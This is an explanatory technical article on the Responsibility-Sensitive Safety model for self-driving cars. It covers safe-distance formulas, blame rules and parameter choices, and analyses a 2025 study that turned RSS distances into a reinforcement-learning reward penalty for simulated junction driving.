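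Both this form of the formula and the paper's longer one work only for cars that are moving towards each other at the end of the response time. If a car is still drifting away at that point, its sideways stopping distance has the wrong sign, which makes the required gap too large. A designer who copies the formula into a reward has to handle that case separately.

### Dangerous situations, proper response and blame

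RSS calls a situation *dangerous* only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps between two cars are both below their safe distances, since the cars can't touch otherwise. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, and cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, but neither is dangerous alone.

The cars' *proper response*, which is what they must then do, depends on which gap became unsafe last. If one car has been following another and comes too close, the lengthwise gap became unsafe last. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during the response time, but must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If the cars were side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways gap became unsafe last, and both must stop moving towards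 each other.

An agent is responsible for an accident if it broke the limits of its proper response. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* calls the moment when the danger began the "blame time", because the situation just before it determines each driver's duties. Suppose another car cuts in 15 metres ahead of the agent at 30 m/s. The lengthwise gap was already unsafe before the car changed lanes, and the sideways gap became unsafe last, so the danger began then. The other car had to stop moving sideways and didn't, so it is to blame if they crash.

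Under the fifth rule, when the other driver fails to respond properly, the agent must still take evasive action if it can do so without violating its duties towards everyone else. So RSS may require the agent to get out of a danger that it did not cause.

Right of way follows the same logic. A car with a green light has priority, but it must stop if it has enough room and another car is stuck in the junction. Mobileye acknowledges that RSS can put all the blame on the car that had priority, even where most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. The company defends this as caution, since its own car should never be cleared of blame that a human would assign to it. That works for a manufacturer checking its own vehicle, but it is less suitable for dividing fault between two strangers.

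An accident involving a hidden vehicle can be nobody's fault. Suppose the agent follows a car that swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the agent hits that vehicle. The agent was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The swerving driver wasn't doing so, but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making the agent always allow for a stopped vehicle hidden ahead. The agent would then need a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², even with no response time, and they note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less.

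To test whether these judgements match common sense, Mobileye applied RSS to 37 types of situation that lead to crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had found that these types account for about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. The coverage is broad, but Mobileye was assessing its own model.

### What the no-collision claim assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, no collisions occur. The proof covers any two cars that start in a situation that isn't dangerous. They can't collide without first entering a dangerous one. When they enter one, the safe distance leaves enough room for their proper responses to return them to safety or stop them from approaching each other. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation.

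The RSS safety guarantee also has to hold when a car faces several others, so RSS never requires a front car to speed up when another car approaches from behind. That duty could conflict with the duty to brake for a third car further ahead, and the pairwise proof would then fail.

The claim holds only if *all* drivers follow the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this unrealistic, but accepts that RSS helps to formalise responsibility. Even when others break the rules, a car that responds properly on a single-lane road won't hit the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. RSS doesn't prevent others from hitting the agent. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) states the full guarantee more cautiously, saying that accidents resulting from driving decisions should become "rare"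 if everyone complies.

The proof also assumes perfect sensing. It covers the decisions a car makes when it knows every visible road user's position and speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in that knowledge as a separate problem. The car must also be physically able to react within $\rho$ and brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ on the road surface it is on, so a burst tyre or a software fault breaks the guarantee.

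### How the parameters decide what is risky

The safe distance that the formula gives depends on the values assumed for its parameters. The table starts from the 42-metre safe distance, with both cars at 30 m/s, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | In seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 m | 1.4 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 instead of 6 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 |
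| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 66 m | 2.2 |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 m/s² | 53 m | 1.8 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 98 m | 3.3 |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate before it reacts | 34 m | 1.1 |

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) describes the first rule as a mathematical version of the two-second rule from driving school. At 30 m/s, the two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres. Of the two braking values in the worked example, one gives a safe distance shorter than this and the other gives a longer one.

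Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for every second that the agent spends inside the safe distance. An agent that always follows at 60 metres is never penalised if the assumed braking is 6 m/s², but the same driving is penalised every second if the assumed braking is 4 m/s², giving a return of −20 at a discount factor of 0.95.

The well-behaved car, which settled 25 metres behind the truck with both vehicles at 15 m/s, also changes from safe to risky under the weaker braking. Its safe distance is 16.5 metres with the stronger braking and 27.8 with the weaker. The tailgater, at 5 metres, is too close under either setting. The parameters matter most for ordinary driving, where an agent spends nearly all of its time. Two experiments that both penalise RSS violations may therefore penalise quite different behaviour, and their results mean little without the parameter values.

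Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a larger $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ allows for harder braking by the car ahead but makes the driving more defensive. An infinite value would require the agent to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, which would make normal traffic impossible. They argue that regulators should choose the parameter values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. They also suggest that a robotic car could have a shorter response time and a higher minimum braking than a human-driven one.

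### Fitting the parameters to recorded driving

Another option is to set the values from naturalistic driving data, which record ordinary drivers on everyday trips. Researchers have calibrated RSS for car-following this way. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on an extended version of RSS, cites one such study in *Transportation Research Part C*, along with others that evaluate the safety of RSS and its effect on traffic efficiency.

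*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of surrounding traffic, replaces fixed acceleration and braking limits with limits inferred from the recorded paths of the vehicles in each scene. It does this because the limits vary with the weather, the road surface, the vehicle and the driver, and it aims to make the model more realistic and less conservative. The response time stays fixed, at 0.8 seconds on motorways.

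However, recordings show how hard drivers usually brake, while $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is supposed to cover how hard they might brake in an emergency. Suppose no front car in a data set brakes harder than 5 m/s², and a designer uses that value with a minimum of 4 m/s² for the agent. At 30 m/s the safe distance is 49 metres, but if a front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the agent needs 83 metres. Calibrating against recordings is better suited to finding which gaps people regard as normal, and a designer could use it to check that a penalty doesn't punish most human drivers.

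In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that worst-case assumptions typically make a vehicle overly conservative. They learn from real driving data how drivers divide responsibility for avoiding a collision in different scenes, and use this to set limits on the vehicle's control. This may work better in dense traffic, where people rely on each other to make room. But the vehicle then depends on others doing their learned share, while the RSS distance for car-following accounts for any braking by the front car up to a stated limit.

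### Road grip and measurement error

None of the formulas contains a term for road friction. If a wet road halves both cars' braking, from 6 and 8 m/s² to 3 and 4 m/s², the safe distance at 30 m/s rises from 42 to 68 metres. An agent that still uses the dry values would be 26 metres short. If only the rear car's braking is halved, because its tyres are worn, it needs about 125 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that designers can set the parameters differently for wet roads, ice and snow. The formula can then account for a change in grip, but someone has to know the grip before the emergency. How slippery a road is often becomes clear only when the car brakes hard. The limits that *SafeCast* infers from surrounding traffic could help, but there is little data to infer them from where nobody has braked hard.

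Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the agent estimates the speed of the car ahead at 30 m/s when it is really 27, the true safe distance is almost 11 metres longer than the agent calculates. The 2017 paper distinguishes a *miss*, when the sensors report a dangerous situation as safe, from a *ghost*, when they report danger that isn't there. Ghosts are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

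One of the paper's two answers is that a comfortable ride keeps the car well beyond the minimum safe distance, so ordinary errors rarely matter. This is plausible for a planner that aims for comfort, but less reassuring for an agent that learns from a penalty which disappears exactly at the safe distance, because a reward for progress will lead the agent to drive close to that limit.

The other answer is to use three independent sensing systems and act on the majority. If each misses a danger with probability at most $p$ and reports a ghost with probability at most $p$, the majority makes either mistake with probability at most

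$$6\,c\,p^2$$

where $c$ measures how far the systems fail together and equals 1 if they fail independently. To reach one mistake per billion hours, each system then needs an error rate of only about one in 77,000 hours, which a company can check with around 100,000 hours of recordings. But if the systems always fail together, $c$ rises to $1/p$ and the benefit disappears. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar see ghosts. They give no measured value for $c$.

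*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, lists two later extensions that build uncertainty into the rules. PURSS accounts for uncertain perception, and RSS+ aims to reduce risk before a situation becomes dangerous.

### IEEE 2846 and Mobileye's own use

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, covers part of what the 2017 paper wanted regulators to settle. For a set of traffic scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety model. IEEE describes the need for the standard as technology-neutral, so it isn't an endorsement of RSS. It does not cover perception or prediction errors, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

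The standard is still active. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment covering more scenarios and types of road user was available as an approved draft in May 2026, with formal publication due that summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025. It includes methods for finding values or ranges for the assumptions, a question RSS leaves open.

People connected to Mobileye took part in the IEEE group's early work. Jack Weast, whom Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thank for help with the fourth revision of their paper, chaired the group for more than two years. IEEE (2022) reported that he had stepped down and taken a new position at Intel, which then owned Mobileye. By May 2026 the group had an interim chair from Waymo, and neither Mobileye nor Intel was among its eight voting companies, which were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox.

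Mobileye continues to promote RSS. In 2023 it described the model as the basis of its vehicles' driving policy and said that individual countries could tune it, for example by requiring larger gaps. Its website still listed RSS among its technologies in July 2026. These are Mobileye's statements about its own product, and they don't include the parameter values its cars use. In an undated job advertisement, *Reinforcement Learning Researcher (CTO Team)*, Mobileye also sought someone to help build a planner that uses reinforcement learning for complex, interactive traffic.

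### Where learning came in

The 2017 design also included learning, but for a different task from RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe driving as a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward that may depend on comfort, the desired speed, the route and the car's position relative to others. They want to learn the long-term value of each possible action.

They argue that learning this value for individual steering and braking commands works badly. When an agent makes ten decisions a second, starting a lane change now gives almost the same result as starting it a tenth of a second later, and the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. They therefore let the agent choose among larger manoeuvres, such as settling two seconds behind a particular car or moving to the centre of the next lane. Combining the sideways goals, the speed and following goals, their timing and the level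 of aggressiveness gives roughly 10,000 options.

For each option, the planner works out a path over perhaps ten seconds and averages the reward along it. This is usually enough to choose well, but learning helps when the consequences come later. For example, a car stuck behind a slow truck shortly before its exit has to judge whether it can overtake and still make the exit. A learned estimate can include the exit, which the average over the next few seconds leaves out.

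RSS is separate from the policy and constrains the commands that the policy sends to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed these constraints for extreme cases and hoped that a comfortable policy would rarely need them. In their 2016 paper, they had likewise used hard constraints to keep rare accidents from adding noise to the learned part. They also state in the 2017 paper that the definition of RSS doesn't depend on how a designer implements it. Other researchers have since used RSS as an action filter around a learning agent, and some have included the safe distance in the reward.

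Using the safe distance as a penalty is an adaptation of RSS, and it changes what the rules do. RSS permits an agent to be in a dangerous situation as long as it responds properly, while a distance penalty applies as soon as the gap is too small, even if another driver has just cut in. The agent can also choose to accept the penalty in exchange for a larger reward. For example, if overtaking earns 3 points and requires two seconds inside the safe distance, at a penalty of 1 point per second, the agent gains 1 point by overtaking. If RSS were a hard constraint, the agent would have to brake once the response time was over, regardless of the reward for overtaking.

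## Turning the RSS safe distance into a penalty

Abouelazm and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 review that vehicle-safety standards such as ISO 26262 don't define safety in a form that a designer could write into a reward. A year later, in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and a team from the same group at the German research centre FZI instead converted RSS safe distances into a risk term and built a complete driving reward around it. Their agent drives through junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, at up to 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

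### Priorities turned into weights

The reward has several objectives on numbered levels, an arrangement that Abouelazm and colleagues took from *rulebooks*. A rulebook ranks driving rules in a graph, so that a planner can check the most important ones first. The learning algorithm they used needs a single number at each step, so they turned each level $i$ into a weight:

$$w_{L_i} = \beta^{\,i-1}, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

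| Level | What it scores | Weight | Weighted range per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights | 1 | −1 or 0 |
| L1 | Progress along the route | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| L1* | Risk | 1 | −1 to 0 |
| L2 | Driving style: speed and position in the lane | 0.25 | −0.25 to 0 |
| L3 | Comfort | 0.0625 | −0.0625 to 0 |

The method comes from a reward by Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They gave each level a coefficient and weighted each rule by the product of the coefficients from the top level down to its own. With a coefficient of 1 at the top and β at every level below, the weight at level $i$ is $\beta^{i-1}$. In their reward, every coefficient was normally 1. When an obstacle blocked the lane and the car had to cross a solid line to get round it, the penalties for leaving the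 lane or the road fell to a tenth, while the collision penalty kept its full weight. The 2025 reward uses the same weights in every situation.

Rulebooks often rank progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues rank it near the top because an agent that gains almost nothing by moving may learn to stand still. They give risk the same priority, and the largest possible risk penalty equals the largest possible progress reward.

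The progress reward is the distance the car covers in a step divided by the distance it could cover at 6 m/s. At the desired speed of 4 m/s, it is 0.67. Half of the style penalty depends on how far the speed is from 4 m/s, and half on how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The comfort penalty averages acceleration, steering rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each as a share of its maximum. Taken literally, the printed formula would reward braking because it has no absolute-value signs, but presumably it should use magnitudes.

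All of this applies only while the drive continues. On the step that ends it, a terminal reward replaces every other term. Reaching the goal earns 50, or 25 if the car arrives too far from the lane centre. Leaving the road costs 50. A collision at speed $v$ gives

$$-50\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{6}\right)$$

which ranges from −25 for the gentlest touch to −50 at top speed, and is −41.7 at 4 m/s. Abouelazm and colleagues adapted this from the LeTS-Drive reward, so that an agent which can't avoid a crash still gains by slowing down. The formula doesn't consider what the car hits. It also makes leaving the road at least as expensive as any crash, so an agent that has to choose between the verge and a slow collision loses less by colliding. Running out of time costs nothing, because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do.

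### From a gap to a penalty

To turn gaps into a penalty, Abouelazm and colleagues use an *ellipsoid function* from earlier work on path planning and lane-free traffic. They call the result a *risk field*:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{\left[\,1 + (g_x/r_x)^{p_x} + (g_y/r_y)^{p_y}\,\right]^4}$$

Here $g_x$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap between the two vehicles, which is the lengthwise distance between their centres minus half the sum of their lengths. The sideways gap $g_y$ is the sideways distance between their centres minus half the sum of their widths. The radii $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the gaps the designer wants the agent to keep.

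Suppose another car is straight ahead, so that only the lengthwise gap matters. The penalty then depends on the gap as a share of the radius:

| Gap ÷ radius | Penalty with exponent 4 | Penalty with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The penalty is not quite zero at the desired gap, so the agent has a slight incentive to keep a larger one. A higher exponent keeps the penalty high for longer as the gap grows, then makes it drop more steeply. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the exponent is 4 for the longitudinal gap and 2 for the lateral gap. For oncoming cars and static obstacles, these values are swapped because passing safely depends on lateral clearance. For crossing vehicles, both exponents are 4.

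The two terms inside the bracket are added, so a large gap in either direction brings the penalty close to zero. This preserves the RSS rule that a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are too small. With a desired sideways gap of 0.5 metres, a car level with the agent in the next lane, 1.7 metres away, gives a penalty of about 0.00004. Passing a parked car with 0.4 metres to spare gives a penalty of 0.25.

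All the calculations here set negative clearances to zero, a step the printed formula doesn't include. Without it, the formula gives almost no penalty for a car straight ahead. The sideways distance between the centres is then 0, so if both cars are 1.8 metres wide, $g_y$ is −1.8 metres, and with a radius of 0.5 metres its square term is $(-3.6)^2 \approx 13$. The penalty would be at most 0.00003 even with the bumpers touching, and an agent trained on it would hardly respond to the car in front. That can't be the intention, because Abouelazm and colleagues describe a penalty that peaks at 1 when the clearance runs out, and they want a substantial penalty when both distances are below the touching distance. Setting negative clearances to zero gives that behaviour.

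### Fixed radii and RSS radii

The agent receives two of these penalties, each with a weight of 0.5. They use the same function with different radii.

The *geometric* penalty uses fixed radii of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, which represent the clearances drivers typically keep. The *dynamic* penalty uses speed-dependent radii, most of which are RSS safe distances. The lengthwise settings are a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 6 m/s² during that time, and braking of at least 4 m/s² by the agent and up to 8 m/s² by the car ahead.

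For an agent that follows another car, with both at 4 m/s, the dynamic radius is

$$r_x = \underbrace{1.2 + 0.27}_{\text{response time}} + \underbrace{\frac{(4+1.8)^2}{2\times 4}}_{\text{braking}} - \underbrace{\frac{4^2}{2\times 8}}_{\text{car ahead}} = 1.47 + 4.205 - 1 = 4.675\text{ m}$$

A static obstacle is treated as a car ahead with a speed of zero. For an oncoming car, both vehicles' stopping distances count.

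| Situation | Lengthwise dynamic radius |
|---|---|
| Following a car, both at 4 m/s | 4.7 m |
| Obstacle ahead, agent at 4 m/s | 5.7 m |
| Oncoming car, both at 4 m/s | 11.4 m |
| Obstacle ahead, agent standing still | 0.7 m |

When two cars approach each other, RSS allows the car in its own lane to brake more gently than the car in the wrong lane. Abouelazm and colleagues use the same minimum braking rate for both cars in their reward, so the radius is the same whichever car is in the wrong lane.

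The RSS formula for sideways distance suits only cars that are moving towards each other, so the paper extends it to distinguish four cases. It uses sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and braking between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s². If both cars drift towards each other at 0.5 m/s, the radius is 1.10 metres. If the agent drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a car that is moving away at the same speed, the radius is 0.39 metres, by the same reasoning as for a car ahead. If the cars are moving apart, the agent needs no dynamic clearance, so the radius is zero. The program has to handle this case separately because the risk field divides by the radius.

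The remaining case is an agent that moves away too slowly from an approaching car. Its radius is the distance the other car can cover during the response time, minus the distance the agent covers. If the other car approaches at 0.5 m/s and the agent retreats at 0.1 m/s, the radius is 13 centimetres. But the other car is still closing in at the end of the response time. If it then brakes at 0.4 m/s² while the agent keeps retreating at 0.1 m/s, the gap shrinks by another 26 centimetres. A full worst-case calculation would therefore give 39 centimetres, three times the published radius.

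The sideways formulas also leave out the margin $\mu$ that RSS adds because cars wander within their lanes. For two cars that hold their lanes exactly, the dynamic radius is less than 3 centimetres. In practice, the fixed radius of 0.5 metres replaces the margin.

### Crossing vehicles

For vehicles on crossing paths, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the dynamic penalty with one based on TTC. They draw a circle around each vehicle, just large enough to contain it, and calculate when the two circles will touch. If $\Delta p$ is the difference between the vehicles' positions, $\Delta v$ the difference between their velocities, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the radii of the circles, then the time $t$ satisfies

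$$\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2 t^2 + 2(\Delta p\cdot\Delta v)\,t + \lVert\Delta p\rVert^2 - (R_1+R_2)^2 = 0$$

The smaller positive solution is the moment of first contact. If no solution exists, the circles never meet.

Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, approach a junction at right angles. Both travel at 4 m/s and are 12 metres from the point where their paths cross. The circle enclosing each car has a radius of 2.4 metres, and the two circles touch after 2.1 seconds. This is a cautious estimate, because each circle is 4.8 metres wide, much wider than the car, so the circles can overlap even when the cars would miss each other.

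The text describes a worst case in which both cars accelerate towards each other as hard as they can, but the equation has no acceleration term, so a designer has to decide which speeds to use. If the designer uses 5.8 m/s for each car, the speed it would reach after 0.3 seconds of full acceleration, the time falls to 1.5 seconds.

The penalty grows as the TTC gets shorter, on a logarithmic scale:

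$$\mathcal{P} = -\log\left[\max\left(0.1,\ \min\left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{7},\ 1\right)\right)\right]$$

The TTC penalty is zero above 7 seconds and stops rising below 0.7 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1, which is true only if the logarithm has base 10. With the natural logarithm, the default in most programming languages, the maximum would be 2.3. After weighting, this term alone could then subtract 1.15 from the reward at each step, more than the largest possible progress reward. With base 10, the penalty for the two cars at the junction, whose TTC is 2.1 seconds, is 0.51, or 0.26 after weighting.

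The dynamic term for crossing traffic therefore does not use the RSS distance formulas, so an improvement in a junction test could come from the TTC part, the fixed clearances or the RSS radii.

When several road users are near, the penalty uses only the highest risk among them. RSS likewise requires a car to obey the strictest of its limits. But a second, slightly smaller danger then adds nothing to the penalty.

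### How much progress can outweigh the penalty

Return to the agent that follows another car with both at 4 m/s, and suppose it keeps only half the dynamic radius, a gap of 2.34 metres. The dynamic penalty is 0.78. The geometric penalty is only 0.015, because the gap is longer than the fixed radius of 2 metres. The weighted total is

$$0.5\times 0.785 + 0.5\times 0.015 \approx 0.40$$

The progress reward is 0.67, so the agent still gains 0.27 a step while driving at half the RSS safe distance. The penalty exceeds the progress reward only when the gap is below about 1.5 metres.

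If the agent can follow at the same speed with a longer gap, it earns more total reward than by tailgating, because it makes the same progress and avoids the penalty. The progress reward and the penalty conflict when keeping a safe distance takes time.

Suppose the agent can either follow the other car through the junction at this short gap, which takes ten steps, or wait 30 steps for a clear road. The goal is 50 steps away if it goes now and 80 if it waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, the success reward of 50 is worth 30.3 now if the agent goes and 22.4 if it waits. Waiting also incurs a style penalty of 3.3 because the car stands still. Leaving the progress reward aside, waiting lowers the return by 11.1 in total. The risk penalty for going is 3.8, so the agent should go unless the added risk of a crash outweighs the difference.

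If a crash would happen almost at once at 4 m/s, it would cost 41.7 and the 30.3 that the agent would otherwise have earned. The agent should accept a crash risk of up to

$$\frac{11.1 - 3.8}{41.7 + 30.3} \approx 10\%$$

Without the risk term, the agent should accept a risk of about 15%. The penalty makes the agent more careful in this example, but it would still take a risk that no driver should take. A different gap or waiting time would change the figures, but the penalty can never exceed 1 per step, and arriving late always reduces the value of the success reward.

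A year later, the group moved risk above progress. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 reward collapses its hierarchy into one number, which limits how far the agent can use the hierarchy. They rank safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and estimate the returns for each objective separately. Taking the objectives in that order, the algorithm discards any action that is worse than another by more than a set tolerance, so progress affects the choice only among actions that are about equally good on risk.

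The tolerance is essential because without it the agent might give up much of its progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and could end up standing still. Abouelazm and colleagues report fewer collisions than with a weighted sum that follows the 2025 scheme, though the two methods differ in learning algorithm as well as in the order of the objectives.

### The blocked lane under these weights

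The 2025 paper adds a risk term because, in a blocked lane, crashing can incur a smaller penalty than waiting endlessly. With the paper's published weights, however, waiting would incur the smaller penalty even without the risk term.

A car that stands still earns no progress reward. It is 4 m/s below the desired speed, which gives a style penalty of 0.5, or 0.125 after weighting. Waiting forever at a discount factor of 0.99 then costs

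$$\frac{0.125}{1-0.99} = 12.5$$

and a crash costs between 25 and 50. The crash penalty of up to 50 and the low price of standing still are enough to settle the matter. A reward with only progress and traffic rules would do so too, since it charges nothing for waiting.

Waiting forever incurs a smaller total penalty than the gentlest crash as long as the discount factor is below 0.995. The published table of reward parameters doesn't list the discount factor. The value of 0.99 comes from *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* by Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), who trained a different algorithm on similar junctions. Bogdoll and colleagues used 0.997, which would make the total penalty for waiting forever 41.7, more than the penalty for any crash below 4 m/s.

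Not penalizing the time-out offers some protection here. Even with a discount factor of 0.997, the agent must wait 305 steps before the total penalty for waiting exceeds 25. If the drive times out sooner and the algorithm treats the time-out as a terminal state, waiting is still the better choice.

The risk term increases the penalty for waiting, and the increase is larger the closer the car has stopped to the obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99 again, the total penalty for waiting forever is about 13 at 3 metres from the obstacle, 15.6 at 2 metres and 33.5 at 1 metre. Below about 1.3 metres, it exceeds the penalty for the gentlest possible crash. An agent that has stopped 1 metre away and can't reverse would therefore be penalised less for nudging into the obstacle than for waiting.

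Nearly all of this extra penalty comes from the fixed radius of 2 metres. The RSS radius shrinks to 0.7 metres when the car stops, and at 1 metre it adds only about 0.5 to the total. An agent can easily avoid the problem by learning to stop 2 metres back, which the penalty encourages. But the problem shows that waiting is better here for reasons other than the risk term. The term is more useful when a crash is uncertain, as in the choice between going and waiting at the junction.

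### What the penalty loses from RSS

Suppose the agent is driving at 4 m/s when another car cuts in 2.34 metres ahead at the same speed. Under RSS, the other driver is to blame for the danger, but the 2025 reward penalises the agent by 0.40 per step from the moment the car cuts in.

The penalty does push the agent towards the right response. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second, the gap grows to 2.84 metres and the agent's speed falls to 2 m/s. Its dynamic radius drops from 4.7 to 1.7 metres, and the risk penalty falls below 0.001. The agent then receives a reward of 0.27 per step, about the same as it would by staying close at 4 m/s. About a second later, the gap is long enough for it to speed up again and receive the full 0.67. This higher reward makes up for the short period of braking, which RSS would require regardless of the reward.

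The reward gives less useful guidance before danger arises. The penalty for following at exactly the safe distance is only 0.03 per step, but it can be 0.40 when another car cuts in. An agent could learn from this to follow too closely for others to merge, because it is penalized for danger that other drivers cause. A reward that accounted for blame could assign the penalty to the driver who cut in rather than the one behind.

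The reward also does not check whether the agent brakes as RSS requires. The risk term gives a braking agent and an accelerating agent the same penalty if their positions and speeds are the same at that moment. Their penalties can differ only in later steps, and the agent has to learn to expect this.

The RSS proof doesn't apply to an agent trained with this penalty, because it assumes a proper response every time a situation becomes dangerous. A penalty of at most 1 per step discourages improper responses but doesn't rule them out. In the 2025 design, the agent chooses a target speed and a position in the lane, a planner turns these into a path, and a controller follows it. The design has no RSS check that could stop an unsafe choice.

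Even a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain would not restore the guarantee, because the agent learns only an approximation of the best policy from the situations it meets. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* notes that agents encounter only a fraction of the rare cases during training, so they can still behave unsafely in the others. It describes verifiable safety guarantees for learned driving policies as an open problem and mentions designs that leave collision avoidance to a component separate from the learned policy.

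## What the RSS-based penalty changed at simulated intersections

There is no proof to support the risk term, so the evidence for it comes from how trained agents drive. In the 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents on three versions of their reward, only one of which included the risk term, and recorded how each agent's drives ended at intersections it had not seen in training.

### The junctions, the agent and the three rewards

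The junctions are in Town04, one of CARLA's maps. The agents trained at three T-junctions and four crossroads and were tested at one other T-junction and two other crossroads. Each drive starts a set distance before the junction. The simulator places vehicles and stationary obstacles at random and varies the vehicles' shape, speed and position in the lane. *Traffic density* is the number of vehicles and obstacles divided by the maximum the scene allows. The tests used densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

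The agent receives a small image from a forward camera, a grid of lidar points, its own speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn left". The risk term instead uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which the simulator can supply exactly. The agent therefore has to learn from images and lidar which situations bring a penalty. This may be hard for the RSS part of the penalty, because the safe distance depends on the other vehicle's speed, and the published list of inputs includes neither that speed nor earlier images from which to estimate it.

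The learning algorithm is a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action on a fixed list. Here, each action combines a target speed with a sideways offset from the lane centre.

The three rewards build on each other:

- The *basic* reward covers traffic rules and progress.
- The *style* reward adds the terms for driving style, which include staying near the lane centre, and for comfort.
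- The *full* reward adds the risk term.

Abouelazm and colleagues define these versions by the levels they include. The terminal rewards rank above all the levels, so each agent should receive the same crash penalty. Under the style reward, collisions are therefore discouraged only by a penalty that applies when a crash happens, and comparing this reward with the full one shows what the risk term adds. All three agents had the same network, settings and number of training steps.

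### Fewer collisions, more exits

| Density | Reward | Success | Collision | Off-road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Basic | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 2.75 m/s |
| 0.5 | Style | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | Full | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | Basic | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 2.59 m/s |
| 0.75 | Style | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | Full | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
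| 1.0 | Basic | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.42 m/s |
| 1.0 | Style | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | Full | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The paper's abstract reports that collisions fell by an average of 21% compared with the baseline rewards. Replacing the style reward with the full reward lowers the collision rate by 15.9, 23.4 and 23.9 percentage points, an average of 21.1, so the abstract's 21% must be in percentage points. The relative reduction is larger, at 45% for the lowest density, 43% for the middle one and 38% for the highest.

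The agent did not lower its collision rate by driving slowly. Its average speed is within 0.2 m/s of the style agent's at the two higher densities and above it at the lowest, and none of its drives timed out. An agent can lower its collision rate simply by waiting. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collided on only 3% of drives in ordinary CARLA traffic, but it waited for every other vehicle to clear the junction, averaged 1.35 m/s and timed out on 18% of drives.

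With every reward, at most 1% of drives timed out, which means the experiment also provides little evidence about the blocked lane, the example that motivated the risk term. An agent that waited indefinitely behind an obstacle would have timed out, so either the obstacles left room to pass or the agents did not wait.

But off-road exits rose from 0.2% to 7.3%, from 0.1% to 8.9% and from zero to 12.8%. The combined rate of collisions and exits therefore fell by only 8.8, 14.6 and 11.1 percentage points, an average of 11.5 and a relative drop of 18% to 27%. At full density, the full reward resulted in about 24 fewer collisions per hundred drives than the style reward, but 13 more exits.

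The driving-style and comfort terms raised the success rate more than the risk term did. Adding them to the basic reward raised it by an average of 21 points, almost entirely by keeping the agent on the road. Adding the risk term then raised it by another 12 points.

### Whether the agent swapped one failure for another

The totals don't show whether each exit happened on a drive that would otherwise have ended in a collision or on one that the style agent would have completed. But the published weights suggest why an agent that keeps its distance from other vehicles might end up on the verge.

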